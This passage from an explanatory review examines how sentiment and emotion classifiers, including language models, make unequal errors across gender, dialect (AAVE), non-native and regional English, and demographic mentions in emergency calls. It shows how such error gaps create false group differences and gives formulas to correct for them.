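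The consistency across such different tools is the strongest part of this evidence. The significance tests are less informative, because they treat posts by the same person as independent and because with 1.7 million posts even tiny differences can be significant. The study also doesn't separate gender from other possible differences between the men and women on TalkLife, such as age. It counted a classifier as correct when it mistook anger for sadness, since both are negative, so the results may understate errors in identifying specific emotions.

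A mood tag also describes how the author felt, which the text may not show. If men more often attach "excited" to a plain statement, no reader could recover the emotion from the words. Human readers' mistakes fit this explanation. In the 1,001 event descriptions Smirnov and colleagues examined, the most common of five readers' guesses was wrong for 23.4% of men's texts and 18.2% of women's. Training on such labels could add to the problem, but some of the gap may come from the texts themselves.

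An older study found an apparently small gap in the same direction. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, trained classifiers to predict the ratings that British TripAdvisor users gave hotels and restaurants. Thelwall inferred the users' gender from their names, which excluded about 70% of the data. For three-star hotels, the predictions of a model trained on 4,000 reviews by both genders correlated at about 0.78 with women's ratings and 0.76 with men's.

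Both genders had equal numbers of reviews at each rating, so the gap can't come from women giving higher or lower ratings. A shortage of men's reviews in training doesn't explain it either. With 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels, the correlation was between 0.745 and 0.76 for men and at least 0.775 for women, whether the model learned from men, women or both. This supports the idea that men's texts contain fewer clues. The gap may have been small because reviewers write to explain their rating, whereas TalkLife users don't have to explain their mood.

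### How unequal errors create a false difference

In an invented example, an analyst uses a classifier to compare 1,000 posts by women with 1,000 by men. In each set, 400 posts are happy. The classifier recognises 80% of the women's happy posts but only 70% of the men's, and it wrongly labels 10% of the other posts in each set as happy.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are happy | 400 | 400 |
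| Happy posts the classifier recognises | 320 | 280 |
| Other posts it labels happy | 60 | 60 |
| All posts it labels happy | 380 | 340 |

The analyst would report that 38% of women's posts and 34% of men's are happy, a relative difference of 12%, although the two groups are equally happy.

Errors can also hide a difference or reverse it. If 420 of the men's posts were happy, the classifier would label 294 of them correctly and wrongly label 58 others as happy, for a total of 352. Women would still seem happier than men. For research that uses language models to label text, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) defines separate error rates for finding a difference that doesn't exist, missing a real one and getting the direction of a difference wrong.

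Smirnov and colleagues estimated the size of the false difference with this formula:

k̂ = (1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

Here e is the error rate for women, and Δ is how much higher it is for men. In the example, e is 0.2 and Δ is 0.1, so k̂ is 0.8/0.7 − 1, or about 14%. This is slightly more than the 12% above because the formula leaves out posts that the classifier wrongly labels happy.

Across combinations of classifier and mood, k̂ was above 10% in 48% of cases and reached about 50%. These are the averages for half of the moods:

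| Mood tag | Average k̂ |
|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% |
| Furious | 16.6% |
| Lonely | 15.5% |
| Anxious | 12.4% |
| Happy | 9.7% |
| Sad | 8.6% |
| Angry | 5.3% |
| Annoyed | 3.8% |

"Furious" and "angry" have similar meanings but very different values, so the results may depend partly on how people use each tag.

These figures apply fully when a researcher compares men with women. They exaggerate the problem for studies that follow opinion over time, because the formula compares a sample of only women with a sample of only men. If the share of women among people posting rose from 50% to 60%, a classifier with a k̂ of 12.4% would recognise only about 1% more anxious posts, much less than the 20% rise in anxiety reported after the Spanish election. Gender composition alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large, sudden change, but it could explain a small one.

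If the gender mix and the classifier's error rates stay the same, much of the bias cancels out. In the invented example, if the happy share of women's posts rose from 40% to 50%, the number of happy posts recognised would rise from 320 to 400, the correct relative increase of 25%.

An analyst who knows the error rates for each group can correct the result:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (share recognised − false positive rate)

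For women this gives (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.40, and for men (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.40, so the false difference disappears. Thelwall also recommended a separate correction for each gender, but few researchers seem to make one. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed studies that used trained text classifiers and found only one that reported correcting for errors.

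To make the correction, the analyst has to know each author's group and have a sample of similar posts with reliable labels, preferably supplied by the authors themselves. If the labels come from readers who also miss men's emotions, the corrected result will still be wrong.

### Dialect and native language

Dialect can cause larger errors than those found for gender. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "I be out every Friday" describes a habit. A program scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles, dated 2010 to 2014, for features of the dialect. People then labelled the emotions in 875 tweets, about half of which had many of these features. For that half, the researchers used only labels from three African American annotators who speak AAVE.

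SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier built on BERT, found anger in 25% of the tweets in General American English that the annotators didn't consider angry. For tweets with many AAVE features, the figure was 60%. An analyst using SpanEmo would therefore see far more anger among AAVE speakers even if both groups were equally angry.

The other three classifiers with good overall results also wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in AAVE. GPT-4o mini had the largest ratio, 2.8, but its overall false positive rate was much lower than SpanEmo's (12% compared with 37%), so the gap in percentage points was probably smaller. GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often in AAVE. Latimer, a version of GPT trained further on more diverse texts, did only slightly better, with ratios of 2.6 for false anger and 3.5 for missed joy.

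Swearing seems to be part of the cause. Labels from the classifiers and from annotators who don't speak AAVE depended more on profanity-related features of the dialect than labels from AAVE speakers did. "Get your lazy behind out of bed" can be playful, but a classifier that has learned to link rude words with anger may label it as angry.

The labels came from readers rather than the tweets' authors, and each AAVE tweet had only one or two annotators. However, annotators who spoke AAVE generally saw more anger in tweets than the others did, so a reluctance to label tweets angry probably doesn't explain the false positives. The choice of threshold matters more. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it at least 0.05, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer false positives for both groups.

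The researchers also compared the classifiers' output with census data. Neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents had more tweets labelled angry (a median correlation of 0.27 across models) and slightly fewer labelled joyful (−0.10). These correlations don't prove that the labels are wrong, since people in different places may express different emotions. But given the errors in the labelled sample, a map of anger made with these classifiers would be unreliable.

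The evidence on non-native speakers is weaker. *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis* (Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa, 2019) tested four word-list tools, including VADER and TextBlob. The study started from the finding that people writing in a second language prefer words that resemble words in their first language. A French speaker, for example, is more likely to write "fatigue" than "weariness". The researchers put pairs of such synonyms into the template "Talking about [object] made me feel [emotion word]".

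SentimentR, one of the four tools, gave different scores to the two words in 133 of the 292 French pairs, and TextBlob did so in about 20. For Spanish, SentimentR's scores differed in six of 32 pairs. No tool scored the words in any of the 45 Italian pairs differently, because none of those words were in the word lists. The researchers then gave both words in each pair the same value, which removed the significant differences from sentences with negative emotions.

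This shows that a writer's choice between synonyms can change a score, but the sentences came from a template, not from non-native speakers. A difference in score is also not necessarily an error, since the words in a pair may differ slightly in meaning, as "boutique" and "dress shop" do. Finding out whether the tools misread non-native speakers more often would require testing them on those speakers' own texts.

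Some research on regional varieties of English uses real text. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected labelled texts in Australian, British and Indian English to test sentiment and sarcasm classifiers. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), the classifiers performed worse on Indian English than on varieties spoken mostly as a first language, especially for sarcasm. *Far Out* (2026) cites a study in which leading language models had trouble labelling emotions in Nigerian English.

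Other researchers convert standard English into dialects automatically. *Trans-EnV* did this for 38 varieties and found that the accuracy of seven language models fell by up to 46.3%, though on general tasks rather than sentiment. Such results call for caution because, according to *BESSTIE*, rules that change grammar don't capture a variety's vocabulary, spelling or cultural conventions.

### When small gaps matter

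A score gap of 0.02 changes a label only if the score is within 0.02 of the threshold. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.02 in one direction changes about 2% of labels. With a threshold of 0.5, an angry complaint that scores 0.95 keeps its label, but an ambiguous one that scores 0.49 may not. A wrong label may have no effect in a monthly summary, but it could delay a reply to someone who needs help.

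When a classifier's results are averaged, a small bias is more likely to mislead as the amount of data grows. Suppose a classifier labels 30% of posts angry, and bias adds 2 percentage points for one group. With 100 posts per group, the margin of error for each share is about 9 points, so an analyst would have no reason to believe the difference. With a million posts per group, the margin is about 0.1 points, and the false difference would look certain because more posts reduce random error but not bias.

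A recent audit of language models suggests that the mention of a group matters most when a text is ambiguous. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate the urgency of emergency calls on a five-level scale. This isn't sentiment classification, but the method was similar to testing with counterfactual pairs. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 15 calls, in English and Mandarin. In some pairs, only one version mentioned that someone was Black or showed signs of being Muslim. In the others, the person was a man in one version and a woman in the other.

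For the six calls about violence in progress, changing the description shifted the urgency by an average of 0.015 levels. For the nine calls in which the threat was unclear, such as a man standing near a monument, the average shift was 0.207. The urgency shifted by at least half a level in 34 of the 330 combinations of model, call and language, all of them involving unclear calls.

The direction of the effect varied. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the urgency by 0.385 levels when he had left a bag in a subway station but lowered it by 0.233 when he was standing near a monument. A few models caused most of that drop, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the urgency by 1.667 levels. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the urgency by 0.22.

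Guey and colleagues recorded only the level each model chose, not its probabilities. For the violent calls, the models nearly always chose the level for crimes in progress, so the audit may have missed smaller shifts in probability. There were only 15 calls, so other differences between the violent and unclear ones may also have affected the result. Because the audit didn't judge which level was correct, it can't show whether mentioning a group made the models' decisions worse or better.

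If sentiment and emotion classifiers behave in the same way, templates with words such as "furious" could understate the bias in real posts, many of which give no clear sign of what the author feels. Kadan and colleagues found relatively small gaps in such templates.
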